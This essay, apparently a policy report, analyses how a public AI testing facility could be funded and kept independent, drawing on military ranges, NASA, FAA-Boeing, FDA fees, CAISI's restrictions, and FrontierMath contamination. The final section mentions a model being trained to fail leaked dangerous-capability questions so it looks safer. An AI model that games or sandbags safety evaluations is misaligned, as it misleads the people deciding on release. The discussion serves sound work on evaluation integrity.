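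In 2002, Congress directed the defense secretary to aim to pay all of the ranges' overhead from the department's test budgets by the 2006 fiscal year. The same provision, section 232 of the annual defense authorization act, allowed the ranges to charge military users only for costs "directly attributable" to their own tests.

Auditors checked whether the ranges were complying by examining 74 tests, worth about $104 million in all, at five ranges and making follow-up visits to five others. The clearest violations were at two Navy sites. Patuxent River in Maryland, one of the follow-up sites, wrongly charged users about $1.2 million for utilities in the 2006 fiscal year, or 21 percent of its utility costs. It also wrongly charged them about $200,000 for indirect labor. The Navy's weapons division in California, one of the five ranges in the main sample, wrongly charged about $1.8 million for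 utilities the following year.

The Navy thought it was following the rules, since department policy lists utilities among the direct costs that a range may charge for. When several users shared a building, the Navy divided the bill with a formula that included floor space. The commander at Patuxent River defended this as an accepted accounting method and had refused an earlier request to stop. The auditors were stricter and considered a cost indirect if the range couldn't trace it to a single user. On that reading, the same electricity can be a direct or an indirect cost depending on where the meters are. The Navy agreed to change its charges by October 1, 2008.

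The auditors picked the most expensive tests at each of the five ranges instead of a random sample, so the audit doesn't show how common improper charges were across all the ranges.

An AI facility could avoid some of these arguments, because the software that assigns work to AI chips can record which chips each test used and for how long, and the operator can measure the power they drew. The costs of guards and cooling are harder to divide among users. The cost of writing test questions is also hard to divide, because a good set serves many models. Under a rule like section 232, the facility would have to pay for shared questions from its own budget, even though they might be among its most valuable assets.

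A strict ban on charging for overhead can also leave good equipment idle. In one example from the 2008 audit, the AC-130U gunship program bought $90,000 of instruments for its tests at an Air Force range in Florida and left them there. Other programs could have used them, but the rules prevented the range from charging those programs for upkeep, and the range had no other money to maintain them. The Pentagon changed the rules in April 2008 so that users and ranges could agree in advance on who would fund, staff and maintain new equipment. An AI facility would need similar agreements if, for example, one agency paid for an elaborate cyber range that others might want later.

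### What companies pay at the ranges

The U.S. Code's *Use of Test and Evaluation Installations by Commercial Entities* requires commercial users of the ordinary test ranges to pay all direct costs. The contract may also include indirect costs, and the department can let the range's commander decide how much is appropriate. The money goes back to the accounts that paid for the test.

The commander has a good reason to charge for overhead, because a discount for a company comes out of the range's existing budget. Under the Department of Defense fee rules of 2016, a range can't get a larger appropriation to cover indirect costs that outside users don't pay.

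Users must also pay the direct costs of tests they cancel. An AI facility should adopt the same rule. Otherwise, a developer could withdraw its model after a bad first day of testing and leave the public to pay those costs.

Space launch companies long paid less than other commercial users. A 1984 law restricted what the military could charge them for overhead, according to C4ISRNET's *Policy bill backs new revenue streams for US Space Force launch ranges*, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Support to United States (U.S.) Commercial Space Activities* (2019) still set the price of launch services at direct cost. In 2007 the Air Force wing at Cape Canaveral decided to charge launch companies for more of its labor and supplies. Its managers expected this to raise the range's fees by 50 percent but the total cost of commercial launch services by only 0.5 percent, because the fees were a small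 part of that total. The companies' joint venture objected because it had already signed fixed-price launch contracts, and the Air Force agreed to keep the old rates for those contracts through 2011.

As launches multiplied, their effect on roads, power lines and other shared infrastructure became more noticeable. The ranges at Cape Canaveral and at Vandenberg in California handled 114 missions in 2024. In December 2023 Congress had allowed the military to charge launch companies for indirect costs as well as direct ones. For fiscal years 2024 to 2026, the U.S. Code's *Special authority for provision of space launch support services* capped the charge for indirect costs at 30 percent of a company's direct costs and at $5 million a year. The Space Force, which runs the two ranges, has charged the full 30 percent since June 2024, according to a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office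 (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Fiscal year | Estimated direct charges | Estimated indirect charges | Indirect as a share of direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $58.3 million | $14.5 million | 25% |
| 2026 | $88.7 million | $16.0 million | 18% |

The share falls because the biggest users reach the cap. Once a company's direct costs pass about $16.7 million in a year, further launches add nothing to its indirect charge. The Space Force expected both SpaceX and United Launch Alliance to exceed the cap in both years, and estimated that without the cap the ranges could collect about $3 million more in 2025 and $11 million more in 2026. The companies that use the ranges most therefore pay the least overhead per dollar of direct cost. A similar cap at an AI facility would favor the developers with the most models to test.

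A percentage charge also depends on good records of direct costs, which the Space Force didn't have. GAO cites a 2022 Air Force audit that found the Space Force could collect another $4.2 million a year by improving its billing. In 2021, for example, it didn't bill SpaceX or United Launch Alliance for high-pressure water at their launch pads. If a company is below the cap, the range also loses $300,000 in overhead for every $1 million in direct costs it doesn't bill.

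Under a new $4 billion contract managed by the firm Jacobs Technology, launch companies order and pay for range services directly (Albon 2025, *Space Force shifts upfront range upgrade costs to commercial firms*). The government previously paid first. The contract is also meant to track the cost of each launch.

The fees are still far too small to pay for modernizing the ranges. The Air Force's fiscal 2027 budget plan includes $1.8 billion for infrastructure at the two launch sites, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Budget Includes $1.8 Billion To Modernize Launch at Vandenberg*. At $16 million a year, indirect charges would take more than a century to raise that much. The departing head of the Space Force has warned that the military might have to limit launches if it can't find the resources to modernize, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Ops Chief Issues Launch Cap Warning*.

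The Space Force can't save up the fees, either. They go into accounts whose money it has to commit within the fiscal year, so they can pay for fiber-optic repairs but not for a bridge that costs over $100 million and takes years to build. The same restriction would be awkward for an AI facility that needed to save for new chips. If it had $25.6 million of chips, as in the earlier estimate for CAISI+, and replaced them every four years, it would need to set aside $6.4 million a year.

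The cap on indirect charges applies only until September 30, 2026. In a memo that May, the Department of the Air Force (2026) told its launch sites to collect indirect costs "as needed" after that date, using a method that companies could understand and comment on. A House subcommittee proposal from the same month, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would keep the cap through 2031.

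### NASA's underused wind tunnels

NASA's full cost recovery created the problem the price formula predicts. *Do NASA's Wind Tunnel and Propulsion Test Facilities Serve National Needs?* (2004), by the think tank RAND, examined 31 of the agency's wind tunnels and engine test facilities and judged 29 of them important to keep. About a third were underused, and RAND warned that full cost recovery put these at risk of "financial collapse".

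A third of the 31 facilities, about ten, were underused. RAND thought only two facilities were dispensable, so at least eight of those ten were worth keeping. For example, all three supersonic tunnels were technically up to date, but only one was well used.

Demand for wind tunnel tests rises and falls with aircraft programs, so even an important tunnel can stand empty for long periods. Average-cost pricing makes this worse. When few companies are designing supersonic aircraft, each test has to cover more of the tunnel's fixed costs, so the price is highest when demand is lowest. If the tunnel then closes, the next program can't use it.

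Full cost recovery shows users what their tests cost and prevents taxpayers from subsidizing profitable companies. It can also expose a facility that nobody needs, but a drop in bookings can't show whether a facility has become obsolete or is between customers. RAND looked instead at which kinds of aircraft and spacecraft the country would need to design and which facilities could test them.

RAND recommended that NASA help pay for essential facilities that were in financial trouble. Running all the important facilities cost about $130 million a year, less than 1 percent of NASA's budget, and the subsidy would have been only part of that. NASA also had a $128 million backlog of maintenance and repairs.

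The number 29 may be slightly high. RAND found that a few NASA facilities duplicated ones at the Defense Department, but it did not study whether the government could save money by merging them.

Five years later, *An Update of the Nation's Long-Term Strategic Needs* (Anton, Raman and colleagues, 2009) removed two of the 29 facilities from the list because the long-term need for them had continued to shrink. Use of the test facilities still varied greatly from year to year. NASA had meanwhile set up an Aeronautics Test Program, which Anton and colleagues credit with progress in supporting the most important facilities. However, a lack of federal investment was forcing the country to keep using old and sometimes inferior facilities.

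Support that keeps a facility open without modernizing it would do less good for AI testing than for wind tunnels. An old wind tunnel can still produce useful measurements of a new wing, but chips with too little memory can't run the newest models at a useful speed.

### What an AI test would cost

CAISI+, the enlarged federal testing center that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, would cost an estimated $67–155 million a year to run. If users had to cover all of that, the price of a test would depend mainly on how many tests the center ran.

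| Tests a year | Price per test |
|---|---|
| 15 | $4.5–10.3 million |
| 40 | $1.7–3.9 million |
| 400 | $170,000–390,000 |

The first row assumes that five developers each test three major models. The last row is too optimistic because a facility running 400 tests would need more staff and electricity than one running 40. Even 40 a year would be a lot by current standards, since NIST put CAISI's total at more than 40 after almost two years.

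These prices also leave out construction. Recovering the estimated set-up cost of $155–275 million over five years would add $31–55 million a year and raise the price at 40 tests to about $2.5–5.3 million.

A large developer could afford this, since a test at $1.7–3.9 million would add only 2 to 4 percent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train. But the developer would have good reason to test on its own machines unless the law or its customers required a test at a public facility. A launch company has fewer alternatives, since it can't easily build its own launch site like Cape Canaveral.

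If the public facility had to recover its full costs from users, private evaluators would be the first to leave. At 40 tests a year, one test would cost about three to thirteen times as much as an entire level 1 audit, the most basic kind that Brundage and colleagues propose. Although open to everyone, the facility could soon serve only developers legally required to use it.

Compulsory tests would stop users from leaving, but if each test costs several million dollars, a developer could save money by calling a new model a minor update that doesn't need one. The law would have to define which changes require a new test, and someone other than the developer would have to apply that definition.

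### Fees, levies and taxes

An AI facility could instead charge only for direct costs, as the military ranges do for military users. If each test had direct costs of $100,000, forty tests would bring in $4 million, and the facility would need another $63–151 million from other sources.

This is a sensible price to charge users because it roughly matches what one more test costs the facility. It discourages frivolous requests without charging anyone for a cluster that would exist anyway. The exception is when the facility is full, because one developer's two-week test then delays another's. A higher fee in busy weeks would encourage developers to book at other times, although it shouldn't apply to urgent safety tests.

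The fee contributes little to the facility's finances. The facility's managers would be tempted to relabel overhead as direct costs, as the ranges did in the 1980s, especially if other funding fell short. A published list of chargeable costs and an outside audit would help prevent this, but they would not make up the shortfall.

A levy on developers could cover the fixed costs. Split equally among five companies, the CAISI+ budget comes to $13–31 million each. The levy would have to be compulsory. If membership were voluntary and one company left, the other four would each have to pay $17–39 million, and rising fees would again drive companies out.

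What the levy is based on also affects how developers behave. A charge per model would discourage them from submitting models, as a high test fee would. A charge based on AI revenue would be easier for small companies to afford, but a company with a powerful unreleased model and few sales might pay almost nothing. That company would have to pay more if the levy were based on the computing power used in training. Such a levy would also give developers a small reason to train just below any threshold where it began, so the charge should rise gradually.

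The thresholds in Anthropic's proposed law could also determine who pays a levy. They would exempt universities and most start-ups. A foreign company that published its models' weights might avoid the levy even if a US agency tested those models, but the public would still benefit from the results.

The last option is to fund the facility entirely from general taxes. Tests would be free to users, so private evaluators could use the facility and developers would have no financial reason to avoid it. Some developers might send it routine work that they would otherwise do themselves. The facility would need strict rules on who may book time, because price would no longer limit demand.

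The military's record suggests that paying for a facility through annual budgets is risky. Legislators can cut maintenance for a year or two without much visible damage, and the users who suffer later may never learn why. CAISI's budget of at most $10 million is also far below $67 million. Still, defense and intelligence agencies would use some of the test results themselves, so it is fair for taxpayers to pay part of the cost.

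| Source of money | Cost to a developer of one more test | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost recovery | $1.7–3.9 million at 40 tests a year | Developers test elsewhere or submit fewer models |
| Direct-cost fees | About $100,000 in the example | Developers request useful tests; the facility may relabel its overhead |
| Levy on developers, with free tests | Nothing | Developers use what they have already paid for; some may try to avoid the levy |
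| Appropriations, with free tests | Nothing | Developers may send routine work; legislators may put off maintenance |

The best arrangement would probably combine a levy with direct-cost fees. Developers would pay the fixed costs whether or not they used the facility, plus the direct cost of each test. Evaluators who published their results would pay nothing, as at the Energy Department's facilities. If evaluators ran ten of the 40 tests, waiving their fees would cost only $1 million a year in the example, or $200,000 for each of five developers. Taxpayers would pay for classified tests that the government requested for its own purposes.

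The law creating the levy should let the facility keep unspent money for later years, so that it can replace its chips. It should also let the facility spend the levy without waiting for an annual appropriation. Otherwise Congress could collect the money from developers and still leave the facility short.

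## How funding and control affect what testers find and publish

A compulsory levy would protect a public test facility from budget cuts, but the facility would still depend on other people. It would need developers to hand over their models, its staff might hope for jobs at those developers, and someone could dismiss its director. Any of these can lead to capture, in which a testing body comes to serve the interests of those it tests, those who fund it or those who control it. A captured tester can choose an easier test, accept a weak explanation or decide not to publish, so it rarely has to falsify a result.

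The company being tested can influence a tester with money, access to its models or the prospect of a job. A facility's largest users can influence its timetable, equipment and rules because the facility needs their business. A government can exert influence through budgets, appointments and orders.

### How Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some safety checks on its behalf. It once appointed these employees itself, and they reported to its staff. Under an arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose, managed, paid and promoted the employees who decided for the FAA whether Boeing's designs were safe.

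By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the House transportation committee in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's software activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39 percent perceived undue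 pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts on other safety questions.

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. FAA engineers might not have caught the flaw even if they had done all the checks themselves. But Boeing's own staff had found an important warning sign, and it never reached anyone with the power to delay the aircraft. Staff at an AI developer may likewise be the best people to find a dangerous ability in a model but have the hardest time reporting it.

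Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer picks for this work and assign advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees and must tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems.

The act also required an expert review, which found in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. The FAA's power to approve appointments had not removed Boeing's power over employees' careers. Amodei compares AI testing with the FAA, and the same problem would need to be solved there if developers' employees did part of the work.

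### What AI evaluators need from developers

Third-party evaluators don't work for the developer, but it can still refuse them access to its next model. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication, which it said was not true of its other published reports. There is no sign that OpenAI removed an unwelcome finding, but readers of an approved report can't tell what the evaluator would have written if it hadn't needed approval.

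A contract can also stop testers from disclosing who funds their work. Epoch AI, a research group, could not reveal that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's set of advanced mathematics problems, until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

Paid audits also give evaluators a financial reason to avoid publishing unfavorable reports. Suppose an evaluator has a $1 million annual contract and expects to keep it for five more years. If an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the evaluator $1.5 million in expected revenue, which is more than its fee for the report.

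OpenAI's embedded assessments address part of this problem, because Apollo is allowed to publicly explain the limits of its work. If Apollo reports finding no problems, readers can then consider how much access it had. But OpenAI still chose the four groups and agreed to how long they would stay, so a group that wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Public testers have similar problems. CAISI needs developers' consent, and its staff could earn far more in industry. It also recruits from industry, as any good tester probably must. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Nothing suggests that such experience has biased CAISI's results.

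An accounting scandal shows how a company can compromise public inspections by hiring the inspector's staff. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of each large accounting firm's audits, and Brundage and colleagues use it as their model for an "auditor of auditors". KPMG, one of those firms, hired staff from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and reviewed its work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG admitted this and other misconduct in 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An AI evaluator who moved to a developer could do similar damage by revealing secret test questions.

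### How large users can shape a facility

A facility that relies on fees is vulnerable to its biggest customer. Suppose that one developer booked 16 of the 40 tests in the earlier CAISI+ example. If that developer left, the lowest price for everyone else would rise from about $1.7 million to $2.8 million. The director would have a strong reason to give the developer the weeks and equipment it wanted, even if nobody altered a test result.

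The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies for reviewing their products. The agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, including target dates for its decisions. The fees paid for more reviewers, and patients got new drugs sooner. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed this using their own data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

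OpenAI's missed-deadline rule would put more pressure on CAISI than the FDA faces, because a drug company that hears nothing from the FDA still can't sell its drug. If CAISI is short of time, it might run a shallow test rather than none.

Large companies have also had privileged access to the federal testing framework that came out of Trump's June order. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the White House meeting on August 4 (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies that weren't invited were left guessing about the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some of those present also had federal contracts at stake, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were pitching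 ideas to keep theirs.

No published account shows that a company changed the framework in its own favor, but outsiders can't read the framework, so they would have trouble detecting such a change. They would also have trouble detecting company influence on the choice of "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing these partners, and wants NIST to publish some.

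### The restrictions on CAISI

CAISI had trouble with its political superiors before anyone restricted its reports. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. It is reasonable to worry about a chief tester who has just left one of the companies he would test, but that concern calls for careful conflict-of-interest rules rather than dismissal within the week. In May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation.

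On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, which came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

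White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so competition between agencies may have been a factor as well as security.

The security concern justifies withholding the details of a working attack, or evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon, but it doesn't justify stopping all reports. CAISI's public work included comparisons of Chinese and American models and warnings about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, defended such research in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that it helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and asked the administration to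 let CAISI publish where possible. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together, so he was not objecting to a national security role in testing.

Five months after the *Journal*'s story, CAISI had not resumed publishing, according to ABC News. Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director.

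Control of the center has moved toward the White House. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage it. Reuters also said that three of the center's senior officials were due to move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

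Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, since an official who helps manage the center and has already told it to stop publishing could also win it a larger budget.

Government control doesn't always keep testers' findings from being published. UK AISI also belongs to a government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. Yet Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that what a government permits its testers to say affects publication more than whether it owns them, though UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately.

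### The unpublished testing framework

The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework in August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on September 10.

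The White House at first gave no public reason for the secrecy. Axios notes that Trump's order classifies the tests of hacking ability but does not specify whether to publish the framework around them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that has often opposed the Trump administration, sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products without oversight from Congress or the public. "Choosing" may be too strong, since the framework is nominally voluntary, but the government's June action against Anthropic gives the argument some support.

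The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the government still declined to release the key documents. On October 30 it told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

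The government cited three exemptions for the framework itself. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as internal deliberations and legal advice. It didn't cite Exemption 4, which protects companies' trade secrets.

Some secrecy would be sensible, since a developer that knew the classified tasks could train its model to pass or fail them. But a government can publish the rules for taking part without revealing the tasks. Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and NASA published rules on such subjects for its wind tunnels. The government says it can't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release, but that is hard to assess without seeing them.

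The secrecy could also affect testers abroad. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models while its US counterpart publishes nothing.

### When the tester is also a customer and an opponent in court

The US government tests AI models, buys them and sometimes fights their developers in court. Its dispute with Anthropic involves all three roles. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government rejected restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

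Courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that this ruling still stood in mid-November.

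During the dispute, the government also had to judge whether Anthropic's models were safe to sell. It cited national security when it imposed the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By July 1 the Commerce Department was preparing to lift the controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

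CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before Anthropic took it offline. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among senior officials and several business leaders. If so, the tests were ignored rather than distorted. Officials who are free to disregard findings can do this even when the tester is fully independent.

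Being a customer can push a government toward leniency, because an agency that relies on a model has a reason not to find it too dangerous to use. A lawsuit pushes the other way, because a bad test result could help the government's case. The NSA's position is especially awkward because its director decides which models count as covered frontier models under Trump's order, while Nextgov reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the supply-chain dispute.

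The director also helps set the threshold for that decision. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. No evidence has emerged that the NSA has judged any model unfairly, but Anthropic could hardly know whether it had while the tests and results are secret.

An earlier plan would have concentrated these roles further. In May, the administration was considering having the Pentagon safety-test models for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Pentagon would then have tested the products of a company it had designated a risk.

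The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest, because its main job is to promote American business. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department for this reason. The Energy Department has classified computers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Defense Department is in a dispute with Anthropic. A separate agency would avoid more of these conflicts. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

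### How well safeguards for independence work

A fixed term is meant to let a director publish bad news without losing the job, but in the United States it mainly makes a dismissal more conspicuous. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the US employment figures, has a four-year term. Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, about a year and a half into her term and hours after the bureau published weak figures. To protect a director, the law would probably also need to limit the reasons for dismissal. The Supreme Court struck down such limits for two agencies led by a single director, in 2020 and 2021, although the head of a small office inside a department might be in a different legal position.

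Multi-year funding has protected agencies better from legislators than from a hostile director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, however, the bureau's new acting director declined to request the next installment. An AI facility could avoid this problem if its levy arrived automatically, but that would not protect its staff. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which shares responsibility for the classified AI tests, has lost a third of its employees and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

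A duty to publish would most directly address what happened to CAISI, but it needs enforcement. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, generally within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41 percent had reported by the deadline, 64 percent had reported by the time of the study, and the government had not fined anyone.

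The law could require a summary of each AI evaluation to be published after, say, 60 days, except for any passages that an official gave written reasons for withholding. An inspector general with the necessary clearance could check those reasons. The government could still keep the details of an attack secret, but it would have to justify each omission and could not block every report with one instruction. The law would also prevent a private evaluator's contract from giving the developer a veto over publication.

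Random assignment has the strongest evidence behind it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where the law required pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit even though the true level was often higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

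The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Rechecking a smokestack is also easier than repeating an open-ended test of an AI model. Still, Anthropic's proposal for random assignment and a common industry fund resembles the package that worked in Gujarat. The proposal would remove the $1.5 million penalty for honesty in the earlier example, because the developer would no longer decide who got the next contract. But an evaluator could still hope for a job at the developer, and if only three evaluators could do the work, each would repeatedly deal with the same few companies.

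There is less direct evidence on bans on holding shares. US law already forbids federal employees from working on matters that affect their financial interests, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. *Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees* (Rajgopal and White, 2014) found that share prices tended to fall after employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sold, and that some had sold before the SEC took action against the company. The SEC replied that its rules had required many of these sales, because employees had to sell their shares before working on a case. A rule that makes testers sell when they are assigned to a company could therefore look like insider trading, or tip off the market. A ban that applies from the day they are hired would be better. Private evaluators need one too, since many of their staff come from developers that pay partly in shares.

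## Who should hold the test questions and data

Unlike a facility's other equipment, test questions and their answers can be copied at no cost, and the owner may never find out. They lose much of their value once a model has trained on them, a problem that researchers call contamination. Some are also dangerous to publish, because the answer key to a good test on nerve agents could help someone make a nerve agent. Whoever holds them therefore has to keep them secret, even from many people with good reasons to check them.

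### How leaked questions distort a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 60 percent of questions of that kind. If 30 of the test questions were in its training data and it memorized the answers, it gets those 30 right, plus 60 percent of the other 70, which is 42, for a score of 72. A better model that can answer 66 percent, and was trained on none of the test questions, scores only 66.

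A leak adds L(1 − q) to the score, where L is the share of questions that leaked and q is the model's true success rate. Weak models therefore gain the most. If 30 percent of the questions leaked, a model that can answer 20 percent of them would score 44 percent.

In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer could instead train its model to fail the leaked questions. The model in the first example would then score 42 and look much safer than it is.

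Developers who train on web text can accidentally include test questions, and Esposito and Zhang cite documented cases of this contamination involving GPT-4 and Llama 2. They think hard questions leak less than easy ones, because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. Running a test can also expose its questions to the developer, unless a secure enclave hides them.

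### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

The dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about who owned the test and who could see it. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

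Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, but under its contract it could not name OpenAI as the funder until the o3 announcement in December. It did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025.

By then OpenAI had advertised o3's score of 25.2 percent, compared with a previous best of 2.0 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch was free to tell them that an AI company was paying, and has acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically.

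OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide o3's development, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But the safeguard was weak. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders can't inspect a verbal agreement, and a ban on training doesn't cover subtler uses, such as choosing the version of a model that does best on the problems.

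The held-out set let Epoch check whether a model had memorized solutions, since such a model should do worse on problems whose solutions its developer had never seen. But the check is rough with only 50 problems. If a model solves about a quarter of all the problems, its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 could differ by up to 13 percentage points through chance alone, so a modest leak could easily go unnoticed.

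Epoch also withheld 20 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a later and harder set. OpenAI had access to the other 28 and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25 percent) and three of the other 28 (11 percent), the opposite of what a leak would produce. Eight solutions are too few to prove much, but this comparison is better evidence than a developer's promise.

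Epoch said it would tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and would tell the public too. It still has a conflict of interest because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch now discloses on its benchmark website.

The website also describes errors, unrelated to OpenAI, in 42 percent of the problems, which Epoch AI addressed in a new version released on June 12, 2026. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore mattered more for judging what models could do than for comparing them. Such errors would be serious in a safety test, because the decision to release a model may depend on whether it crosses a fixed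 threshold.

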